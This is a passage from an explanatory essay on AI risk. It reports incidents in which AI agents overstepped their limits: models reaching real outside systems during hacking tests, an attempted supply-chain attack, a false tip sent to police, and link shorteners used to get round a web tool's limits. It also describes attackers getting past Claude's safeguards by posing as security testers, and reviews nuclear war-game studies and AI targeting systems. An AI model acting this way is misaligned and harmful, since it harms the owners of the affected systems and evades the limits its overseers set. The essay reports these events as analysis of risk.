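- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and this version was about a year old, so unwanted behaviour isn't limited to the most capable models.

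The more severe incidents happened during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems four times. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious.

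AISI had a similar accident. In July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. Some of the AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI later wrote that the model, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra takes such actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

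In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had been told that the targets were simulated, so its behaviour looks more like a mistake than defiance. The effect on the systems' owners was the same. Testers also remove safeguards and ask models to attack things, which ordinary users mostly don't do, so these incidents don't show how often the same models would cause trouble in normal use.

### Incidents among the public

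The best-documented misuse of a released model dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers got around its safeguards partly by pretending to be a security company doing legitimate tests.

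This attack depended on deployment, since the attackers were using an ordinary product. But because the product ran on Anthropic's own servers, Anthropic could see the attack and close the accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen the attack.

A flaw that does little harm to each user can also matter more when a product has hundreds of millions of users. For example, the GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter people reached every ChatGPT user. For that kind of harm, a deployment lead is a better measure of danger than a research lead.

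The early signs of loss of control have come mostly from laboratories and testers, while misuse has come from released products. This is partly because of where people look. Anthropic could search 481 million records of its own models' behaviour. A company that runs a downloaded model in its warehouse probably keeps fewer records and has no staff to search them, and it may have a commercial reason not to report incidents. Agents in ordinary use could be causing small incidents that nobody has recognised.

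None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. They are evidence that safeguards fail in practice, but predicting how a far more capable model would behave after a similar failure requires extrapolation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe what AI would do in a nuclear crisis, so they use war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match, so the models could bluff. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

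In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type for battlefield use. Attacks on the scale of all-out war were rare. No model chose to give in, although some reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with five older models. In each game, one model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. Payne's games began with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, while some of the earlier games began in peace, so the difference in results doesn't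 show that newer models are more warlike.

Unlike those two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in the same game. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated similar teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but could be more aggressive and varied by model. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

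Critics reply, with good reason, that war games exaggerate the danger. A model's choices in a game have no real consequences, and its training data on nuclear crises comes partly from novels, films and strategy books that make crises exciting. Listing nuclear strikes among the options also prompts a model to consider them. No government is known to let an AI order a nuclear strike, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision.

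The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen in a real crisis. But the objection that the models know they are playing a game is weaker than it sounds. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude broke into real systems after being told it was in a simulation. A military planning system may also spend years on exercises and then receive real data in the same format.

The experiments indicate that behaviour changes with the model, the wording and the deadline. That matters even to an army that uses a model only for advice. If it switches suppliers, as the Pentagon now can, the new model might rank the same options differently. A commander with ten minutes to decide could be relying on advice from a model that nobody had tested under time pressure.

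### AI in targeting and planning

Armies already use AI to choose targets, and much of that AI is far from the frontier. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. According to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

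If the magazine's figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A simple formula gives the number of mistakes that get through to a strike:

recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

A much better system with an error rate of 2 percent would make about two mistakes if commanders consulted it 100 times. Lavender made many mistakes because the army used it heavily, and the 20-second checks gave reviewers little chance to catch them. A weaker model that an army uses widely can therefore do more harm than a stronger one that stays in a laboratory.

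Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the American system Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. But with Maven's help an officer could approve up to 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. Systems have improved since then, partly with battlefield data such as Ukraine's, but an army that values speed still has a reason to field a system before it is as accurate as its soldiers.

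The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, a frontier model, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public doesn't know what Claude did. It could have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid, and these uses carry very different risks.

A stronger model can be dangerous even while an army holds it back, because a rival may fear it and act first. If used, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra might do great damage in a single attack on power grids or communications. People may also trust better models so much that they stop checking them. The case for worrying more about widely used weak systems is therefore strongest for ordinary targeting, where harm adds up with each decision, and weakest for hacking, where a single success can spread.

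Targeting mistakes are terrible, but they are far below the scale of catastrophic risk. They would become catastrophic mainly through escalation, if two nuclear powers both relied on fast systems and one responded to the other's mistaken strike before anyone understood what had happened. There is no recorded case of this, but armies classify most of their near misses, and the public learns about AI in war mainly from journalists and from officials who choose to talk.
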